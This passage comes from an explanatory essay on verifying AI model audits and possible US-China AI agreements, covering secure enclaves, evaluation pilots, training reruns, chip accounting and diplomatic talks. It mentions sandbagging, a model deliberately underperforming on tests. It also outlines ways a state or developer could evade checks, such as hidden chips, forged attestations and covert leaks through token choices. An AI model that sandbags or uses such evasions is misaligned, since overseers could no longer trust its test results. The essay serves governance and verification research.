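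Schnabl and colleagues extend the procedure to the model's customers. The enclave publishes its attestation in a public log, and the developer later serves customers from other enclaves, which load a model only if its hash matches the one in the log. Each answer comes with an attestation that links it to the audited model and its score. This guards against a developer passing the audit with one model and selling another. Bluemke, Collins and colleagues had suggested a registry of audited models for the same purpose in *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases*.

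In the prototype, Schnabl and colleagues ran 500 prompts from each of three public tests. On general knowledge, the model scored 51.4% in the enclave and 58.9% on the ordinary graphics processor, mainly because the enclave's limited memory forced them to use a compressed version. A developer could use attestation to prove that it had made the compressed version from the full model, but customers of the full model would be relying on a test of an approximation.

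### The pilots of 2024 and 2026

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for such audits, organised the first trial between two organisations. The British government's AI Safety Institute supplied the test and the AI company Anthropic supplied the model. The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI had published in 2019, and the test was five rows from a public set of biology questions, so neither was secret. The enclave ran on an H100 in Microsoft's cloud.

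The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest agreeing on the computation. They also had to deal with a lot of technical detail, and asked for something as simple as the padlock that a web browser shows for a secure connection.

Harack, discussing this trial in *AI Verification* (April 2026), argued that the approach "could be applied at scale today". That was optimistic, since OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the trial missed its main goal of having two organisations entrust their actual secrets to an enclave.

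Google DeepMind did so in two pilots it announced that August, both using Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights Google keeps secret. In one pilot, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested the model with prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm, and no model had ever processed them. In the other, Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own secret prompts to test whether the model would produce content harmful in Singapore. Both tests ran to completion, but Trask and colleagues give no scores in their technical report, so the pilots provide evidence about the procedure but not about the model.

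The AVERI pilot also differed from the ideal audit in that the model's answers left the enclave, and AVERI's staff decrypted and judged them. This did Google little harm, since anyone can get answers from Gemini, and it allowed for human judgement, which is hard to put into a scoring program.

In the announcement, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, wrote that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The technical report shows how much of this depended on Google itself:

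- Some of the code that runs Gemini is proprietary, and replacing it with open components would have taken too much work. AVERI could therefore neither inspect all of the code nor restrict it to approved functions. It knew this and accepted the arrangement.
- Google publishes the source code of the enclave's operating system, but outsiders can't reproduce the finished files because Google's private signing keys go into them.
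- Google's own services signed and verified the attestation.
- The machine was in Google's cloud.

An enclave is meant to protect its users from the cloud provider, but in this pilot Google was both the provider and the developer being tested. This weakens the usual argument that the provider has no good reason to conspire against its users. The pilot protected AVERI well against accidents, such as prompts being logged and later used for training, which are a large part of the problem, but much less well against deliberate cheating. A third company's cloud would have separated the roles better, as Microsoft's did in 2024, but Google would have had to send its weights outside its own infrastructure.

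Model size is another obstacle. Flash Lite ran on one H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion weights of 8 bits each would need at least 13 such processors for the weights alone. Trask and colleagues say their next step is clusters of enclaves. The team behind the 2024 trial warned that the timing of messages between processors might reveal secrets about the model. NIST, the American standards institute, is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and plans to use the findings in voluntary standards.

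### Who makes the chip and who holds it

Trask and colleagues state that an enclave is not a "trustless system". The cloud provider and the chip maker could defeat it by working together. Most commercial customers can reasonably accept this risk, because both companies would lose a great deal of business if anyone found out.

Rival states have less reason to trust attested hardware, because Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are all American. A Chinese verifier would have to believe that the American government had never obtained the keys these companies use to certify their chips, because anyone with those keys could certify a chip that doesn't exist. Trask and colleagues point out that the secret firmware is the same for every user, so a cloud provider can't alter it to target one victim. That doesn't protect against a chipmaker under orders from its government.

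Physical access is an even harder problem. In 2025, academic researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could break current enclaves and forge attestations that passed as genuine. Intel and AMD replied that their enclaves were not designed to resist such attacks. Customers therefore have to rely on the data centre's guards and locks, which may be good enough in a commercial cloud, but under a treaty the guards would normally work for the state being inspected.

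Who bears the risk also depends on where the chips are. If a state runs its models on its own premises, its secrets stay there and the verifier bears the risk of false attestations. If the state sends a model to an enclave in another country, a break in the enclave's security could also expose the weights. A zero-knowledge proof doesn't create this second risk, because the secret data never leave the prover.

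In its March 2026 *Summary* of a 2024 technical paper, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) judged that existing AI chips may not be secure enough for evaluations that have to withstand well-resourced states. The chips' makers had not designed their security to stop such an attacker from extracting a private key. MIRI, an American group that wants an international agreement to halt or limit AI development, would like verification to succeed, so it has no obvious motive to exaggerate the weakness. Harack is much more hopeful about present technology but sees nearly the same limit. He thinks enclaves are probably good enough for commercial models but not for state secrets, and that it might be "foolhardy" to rely on them if the United States or China tried hard to break them.

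### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to put the hardware in a tamper-evident enclosure, which either erases the keys when someone opens it, as Sandia's treaty monitors do, or shows damage that an inspector can recognise. MIRI wants inspectors to examine chips for tampering and cameras to watch them between visits. If a state had opened 100 of 10,000 enclosures, inspectors who examined 200 at random would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one. This assumes that opening an enclosure always leaves a mark, and MIRI acknowledges that tamper-proofing still needs work. Data centres also constantly repair and replace hardware, which gives their owners innocent reasons to open the enclosures.

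The rivals could also design a chip together, so that neither had to trust the other's manufacturer. Both would examine the plans, watch the production, and take apart a random sample of the finished chips. This is probably unrealistic for the most advanced AI chips, which are extremely complicated and full of trade secrets. MIRI describes a more modest design in which a second computer, attached to the AI chip, does the monitoring. It would have much less work to do, so it could be simpler and easier to secure, and rivals might be able to build it jointly with older technology. They would still face the problem of undetectable tampering that troubled the designers of information barriers for warheads.

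Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from several makers. Each party can then rely on whichever attestation it trusts, and a false result would go unnoticed only if all the enclaves produced the same false result. But the developer has to load its secret model into every enclave, and a single broken one is enough to leak it. If each of three enclaves independently had a 5% chance of being broken, there would be about a 0.01% chance that all three were broken and a 14% chance that at least one was. Using more makers therefore improves soundness but weakens secrecy. The breaks are unlikely to be independent if the makers are all subject to the same government.

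Harack's proposal would run the verifier's tests in a data centre that both sides oversee, rather than on the prover's own machines. Those machines would only produce commitments to their work, and the prover would later bring the data to the shared data centre for testing. The prover's hardware would have a much simpler job than an enclave does, but the verifier would still need a reason to believe that the commitments cover the work the chips really did.

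## Verifying agreements on AI development between rival states, 2023 to 2026

Two states that agreed to limit AI training would each want evidence that the other was complying. Proving every step of a large training run is far too slow, and neither state is likely to trust its rival's chips. Most proposals therefore involve rerunning a small, random part of the declared work and then accounting for the remaining chips.

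### Rerunning a sample of the training

In 2021, computer scientists proposed *proof-of-learning*, originally so that a developer could show it had trained a model itself instead of copying it. Training changes a model's weights in many small steps. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called *checkpoints*, and records the data it used between one checkpoint and the next. A version for inspections could work like this:

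1. The prover puts its checkpoints, training program and data into a Merkle tree and sends the root to the verifier.
2. The verifier picks some segments of the run at random. A segment is the work between two neighbouring checkpoints.
3. For each chosen segment, the prover opens the commitments to both checkpoints and the data.
4. Somebody whom both sides trust starts from the first checkpoint, repeats the training and compares the result with the second checkpoint.

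Each segment starts from the checkpoint that ended the one before, so the prover can't secretly train the model further between segments. The initial weights must come from an agreed source, such as a public random number. Otherwise, the prover could start with a model it had already trained in secret.

If 1% of the segments are false, 300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one, as with sampled proofs. If a share *f* is false, the verifier needs about 3/*f* checks for the same chance, however long the run is. In a run of 100,000 segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.3% of the work. Rerunning a step takes about as much computing as the step itself, far less than producing a zero-knowledge proof of it.

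Random sampling is of little use if a cheater needs to falsify only one segment. In proof-of-learning, the verifier therefore concentrates on the segments in which the weights changed most. Even so, researchers have found that a prover can sometimes produce a log that passes without having done the training honestly.

In 2023, Yonadav Shavit adapted the idea to rules on large-scale training. In his scheme, AI chips occasionally save a fingerprint of the model weights they hold in memory, and their owner keeps enough records to show which training run produced those weights. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and ask the owner to account for each fingerprint. Governments also track chips from the factory, so that nobody can build up a large untracked stock.

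Large training runs are easier to find this way because they use many chips. Suppose a state has a million chips and uses 10,000 of them for a forbidden run. A random sample of 300 chips has a 95% chance of including at least one of the 10,000. If that chip spent a tenth of the year on the run and saved 100 fingerprints at random times, the chance that all 100 missed the run is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%.

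### Telling noise from cheating

An honest rerun often gives a slightly different result, because computers round numbers and the order of additions affects the rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds the result to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and gets 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip adds thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order can change with the type of chip, the software version and the other work the chip is doing.

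These differences prevent the verifier from simply comparing hashes, because two nearly identical sets of weights have unrelated hashes. Software can force a fixed order of additions, but this may slow the chips down and works best if both sides use the same chips. Otherwise, the verifier has to open the full checkpoint and accept any result within an agreed distance of it.

Rounding differences can also grow during training, because every step starts from the result of the last. Shorter segments keep them small but require storing more checkpoints. For a model with a trillion 16-bit weights, one checkpoint takes 2 terabytes, so 100,000 would take 200 petabytes. The prover could delete old checkpoints once the verifier had finished with them.

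A verifier may also want to check a model's answers, for instance to confirm that customers are getting the model that passed a safety test. Because language models choose each token partly at random, DiFR, a method published in 2025, has the provider and the verifier use the same random numbers. An honest provider's tokens should then nearly always match those chosen by the verifier's reference copy. Rounding can still change a token, but mainly when two candidates are almost tied. A different or heavily compressed model differs from the reference copy more often and by larger amounts.

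Suppose, for illustration, that an honest provider's tokens differ from the reference 1% of the time, and those of a provider using a cheaper model differ 5% of the time. In 1,000 tokens, the verifier would expect about 10 differences from the honest provider and 50 from the other. If it raises an alarm at 25, it will wrongly accuse the honest provider less than once in 10,000 tests, and miss the dishonest one less than once in 10,000. The test would be much less reliable if the provider substituted the cheaper model for only a few answers, or if the substitute behaved almost exactly like the original.

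Any tolerance also leaves the provider some free choices in which it could hide data, as the random numbers in the silo scheme's signatures did. If a service producing 10 billion tokens a day could choose freely between two candidates for 1% of them, it could leak 100 million bits a day. At that rate, leaking a model with a trillion 8-bit weights would take about 219 years, but a short message would take only seconds.

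### A data centre that both sides have checked

Anyone who reruns a segment of a training run sees the prover's weights, data and training program, which are some of its most valuable secrets. Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, has published an optimistic argument that cryptography would let the United States and China verify an AI treaty without revealing such secrets. For large training runs, the designers of treaty schemes mostly use a secure building instead of a zero-knowledge proof.

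*Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, contains the most detailed plan of this kind. Under this plan, narrow-purpose verification hardware in the prover's data centres records what the chips do. The shared data centre described earlier, which the report calls a *mutually verified data centre*, tests samples of that work.

If each check releases only a pass or a fail, 300 checks can reveal at most 300 bits, even if someone has rigged the machine. The shared data centre reruns only samples, so it can be small, and a small site is easier to inspect thoroughly than a working commercial data centre.

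It still needs chips that can reproduce the prover's results. Using the prover's type of chip will make the reruns match more closely, but both states have to trust its manufacturer. A simpler chip that they can inspect together will be slower and may need a wider tolerance. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order" in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the full technical report behind the MIRI summary mentioned earlier.

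Harack and his co-authors deliberately made the problem hard for themselves. They assumed that states will be able to spread training over many distant data centres with little loss of efficiency, that better algorithms will quickly make each chip more useful, that militaries and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to cover even this work. Harack and colleagues then judged which agreements states could verify now and which they could verify after five years of serious effort:

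| Agreement | Verifiable today | After five years of serious effort |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for an international goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computations in data centres | No | Yes |
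| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The prediction that agreements covering data centres can be verified relies on equipment that nobody has yet built for this purpose. It is still encouraging, because it doesn't depend on a breakthrough in cryptography. Agreements covering weapons are harder to verify, partly because weapons move around and partly because armies don't want rivals to inspect them.

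### Counting chips and chip-hours

Reruns can confirm that declared work is genuine, but they cannot detect work the prover left out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore separates checking declared work from ruling out undeclared work. For the first, the verifier has to confirm that the models and outputs were produced as claimed and have the required properties. For the second, it has to account for everything that known data centres did and confirm that there are no hidden ones. The paper, led from the American research organisation RAND, covers activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months.

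*Compute accounting* is a way to do the third of these tasks. Suppose a data centre runs 10,000 chips for 90 days, which gives 21.6 million chip-hours. Its owner declares work that took 20 million, and reruns confirm a sample of that work. This leaves 1.6 million chip-hours unexplained, enough for about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations if each chip carries out 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice.

This data centre could not have exceeded a treaty limit of 10²⁵ operations for a single training run in its unexplained time, but ten such data centres working together could have. The verifier therefore has to add up the unexplained time across the whole country.

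The sum is also only as accurate as the figure for the declared work. A prover that exaggerates how much computing its declared work needed could use the difference for undeclared work. The verifier has to estimate how efficiently the declared work could have run, which Baker's team lists as an open research problem.

Accounting for chip-hours requires a reliable count of the chips. Scher and Thiergart point out that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. This resembles the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares the agency's methods one by one with the needs of AI governance. An important difference is that an AI chip looks the same whether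 its owner has used it to predict the weather or to train a forbidden model, so inspectors also need some record of how the chips were used.

New chips could also report their location. A server sends a chip a random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because other things can delay a message. If somebody extracted the chip's private key, another device could answer in its place, so this method again depends on secure hardware.

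Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips, an approach that needs no access to the prover's code. In their example, 128 chips can exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the outside world. The outside connection is fast enough for text but too slow for large-scale training, which would require the groups to exchange *gradients*, the numbers used to adjust the model's weights.

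Exchanging gradients during training can require sending far more data than outputting text. Suppose the outside connection carries 10 million bits a second. If the chips write 100,000 tokens a second and each token takes 32 bits, the text uses about a third of the connection. A full set of 16-bit gradients for a model with 100 billion weights contains 1.6 trillion bits and would take about 44 hours to send, which is far too slow for ordinary training. Training methods that need less communication would shrink this margin. Compressing the gradients a hundredfold, for instance, would reduce the 44 hours to 27 minutes.

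### Six layers

Each method has weaknesses, so Baker and colleagues recommend using several at once. They describe six layers of verification and think that each, if states fully developed it, could provide meaningful evidence by itself:

| Layer | What it would provide | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | A log of what each chip did | The chips' makers may be untrustworthy, and old chips may need replacing |
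| Network taps | A record of the data that chips exchange | The best versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analogue sensors | Measurements such as power use, to compare with the declared work | Interpreting the measurements is an unsolved problem |
| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Accomplices may be few and loyal |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies between people's accounts | Accomplices may lie well |
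| National intelligence | Evidence from spies and intercepted communications | It is adversarial, and other countries can't easily check it |

Cryptography is most useful in the upper half of the table, where it fixes and protects records. A network tap, for example, could store commitments to the traffic between chips. The prover would later declare what work the chips had done, and rerunning that work should produce the same traffic, apart from rounding differences. The tap could be a fairly simple device that both sides build and inspect, and states could attach some versions to existing chips. But no one has yet shown that the traffic determines the work closely enough to rule out hidden work alongside it. Baker's team also lists this as an open problem.

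A *proof of secure erasure* could help by clearing the chips between jobs. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the whole memory, then a fresh random number, and asks for a hash of everything. If a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory has secretly kept 1 gigabyte of something else, it has room for only 79 gigabytes of the random data, which can't be compressed, so it can't compute the right hash. The chip must answer quickly and without outside help, or it could fetch the missing data from elsewhere. The test also covers only the memory that the verifier knows about.

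Scher and Thiergart favour a version of the attached monitoring computer described earlier, called a FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee). It could save snapshots of the AI chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips the AI chip can communicate with. They estimated in 2024 that engineers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips.

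Power meters are cruder, but their readings are harder to dispute. If a data centre draws 10 megawatts and the declared work accounts for only 8, the owner has to explain the other 2. The meters would not reveal what the chips computed, so a state could accept them more easily. Scher and Thiergart doubt that a chip's work could be reliably classified from power use alone when a well-resourced state is trying to disguise it.

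If six independent layers of verification each had a 50% chance of detecting a violation, the chance that at least one would detect it would be about 98% (1 − 0.5⁶). But devices attached to declared chips would miss a violation on undeclared ones. That would leave only the three layers that rely on people and intelligence, and the chance of detection would fall to about 88%. The 50% is an invented number, and nobody has good estimates for any of the layers.

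The layers that rely on people are the closest to ready, because states have used whistleblowers, interviews and spies for a long time. A brief for the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) series lists whistleblower protection alongside software and hardware mechanisms, and warns that companies' own reports don't replace outside oversight. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. Inspectors who can enter a data centre and examine its programs rely less on network taps and cryptographic commitments. Their visits also put more secrets at risk, so the main benefit of cryptography here may be political, since it could let a state accept checks it would otherwise refuse.

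Verification equipment might also be used for spying or coercion. A tap on the connections between a rival's AI chips would expose the rival's data if it leaked, and a device that could stop unauthorised training could also shut down a country's hospitals or banks if they depended on the same chips. Baker's team recommends limiting the scheme to very large uses of computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

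### Hidden chips and outdated limits

The most obvious way to evade these checks is to use a secret data centre. An AI chip might use about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a site with 100,000 chips would need 140 megawatts. Satellites or electricity records could probably reveal a site that large. A site with 5,000 chips would need only 7 megawatts and be much less conspicuous, and Scher and Thiergart warn that several such sites could train a large model together.

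Some proposals would track AI chips from the factory instead of searching for data centers, because a few companies make most of the chips. But even a small error matters. If a country has 10 million AI chips and inspectors can't account for 0.5% of them, the missing 50,000 would be enough to fill ten sites of 5,000 chips each. Records of past sales may miss a larger share, and a state that makes its own chips could hide some before they were counted.

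American export controls limit China's supply of chips. Scher and Thiergart note that this concentrates computing power in fewer countries, so fewer governments would have to take part in a verification agreement. But the controls also encourage China to produce more of its own chips, in factories that outsiders can't easily monitor. Baker's team suggests that verifying how buyers use the chips would allow the United States to relax blanket bans.

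A limit on computing also limits danger only indirectly, and it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given ability each year, a model that took 8 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁵ in three years, and a fixed limit of 10²⁵ would then permit it. States could lower the limit regularly, but they would have to agree each time. A limit on the first, largest phase of training would also miss improvements from later training or from giving a finished model more time to work on a problem.

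Rules about what a model can do would be closer to the real concern, but verifying them would require reliable tests. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered the science of such tests too immature to establish many important properties. A model might also perform worse on a test than it could, which researchers call *sandbagging*. A cryptographic commitment can show that the tested model is the one in use, but not that the test measured its full ability.

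The schemes also need years of work. Scher and Thiergart write that most of the methods they reviewed are not ready for use. Baker's team thinks states could probably get around both the chip features and the attached devices until research makes substantial progress. The team calls for pilot projects and for outsiders to test the designs by attacking them. Amodo, a company in this field, claims in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that such technologies can let both countries pace AI development without naive trust. That claim is closer to what researchers hope to build than to what anyone has shown to work against a hostile state.

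### From a letter to Shenzhen

According to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government in July 2026 to develop the ability to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to write joint guidelines for rapid advances in AI and to prepare verification measures.

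Some Chinese experts have made similar arguments. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University's centre for international security, Dong calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran and what it did. Dong notes that cryptography can prove such facts to outsiders without revealing a model's weights or data. This is some evidence that technical verification has supporters in both countries, although Dong doesn't speak for the Chinese government.

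The official talks have been much narrower. In Manhattan on 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Chinese officials that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel, not as anything like a treaty, and that the American side kept chip export controls out of the talks.

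Within a week, the two governments had agreed on the channel and on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are nearly identical except that the Americans prefer the term "super intelligence". In them, the governments promise to exchange views and report incidents, but do not mention limits or inspections. The next day, President Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a leader in the field should not open it up to a rival, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

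Even an incident channel requires some preparation. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA in *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. The channel can start without cryptographic commitments and signed logs, though these could later help show that a government's account of an incident was complete.

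Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but the meeting produced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). The next day, Trump announced that the two had agreed on "joint guardrails", but he gave no details of what these would be or how they would apply (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026).

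Bessent gave a more specific account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). He said the leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This was the meeting's most concrete promise on AI, but it is also among the hardest to verify because it concerns the weapons and command systems that armies most want to hide. Harack and colleagues expect only limited verification of AI-enabled weapons even after five years of work. The same machine could also run with or without a human in charge, and somebody could switch between the two during a crisis.

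Three days before the summit, the United States tightened its rules on remote access to advanced chips. By then, the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, which left Trump less room to deliver on his promises, according to an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. The governments scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*.

Analysts disagree about how much to attempt. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning American think tank, wanted the American and Chinese presidents to explore slowing the most advanced AI development, arguing that safety research lacks time above all. McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that the United States should combine a narrow dialogue with as much pressure as possible through export controls. Sheehan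 (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", which he describes as modest and pragmatic.

McGuire's objection is serious, but it is partly an argument for verification, which matters most when good faith is missing. The objection counts more heavily against schemes that need years of cooperation before they produce any evidence. The history of the test ban supports some caution, since nearly two decades passed between Sandia's unattended seismic station and a treaty that banned all tests. Working instruments did not lead governments to want an agreement, but they made one easier to defend once governments wanted it.

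On 24 November, twelve Chinese and Western researchers published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), on what the United States and China could do in the meantime. They examine how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They group the methods into oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which they see as complementary, and acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others. They also discuss how to conduct the research so that both sides trust the results.

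Neither government would have to accept a limit before such research began. Engineers from both countries could, for example, build a small shared data centre, load it with a published model and invite each side to try to steal the model or falsify a test. Neither side would have to risk a real secret, and a failure would do little harm. Britain and Norway similarly began their joint work on information barriers for warheads without a treaty between them to verify.
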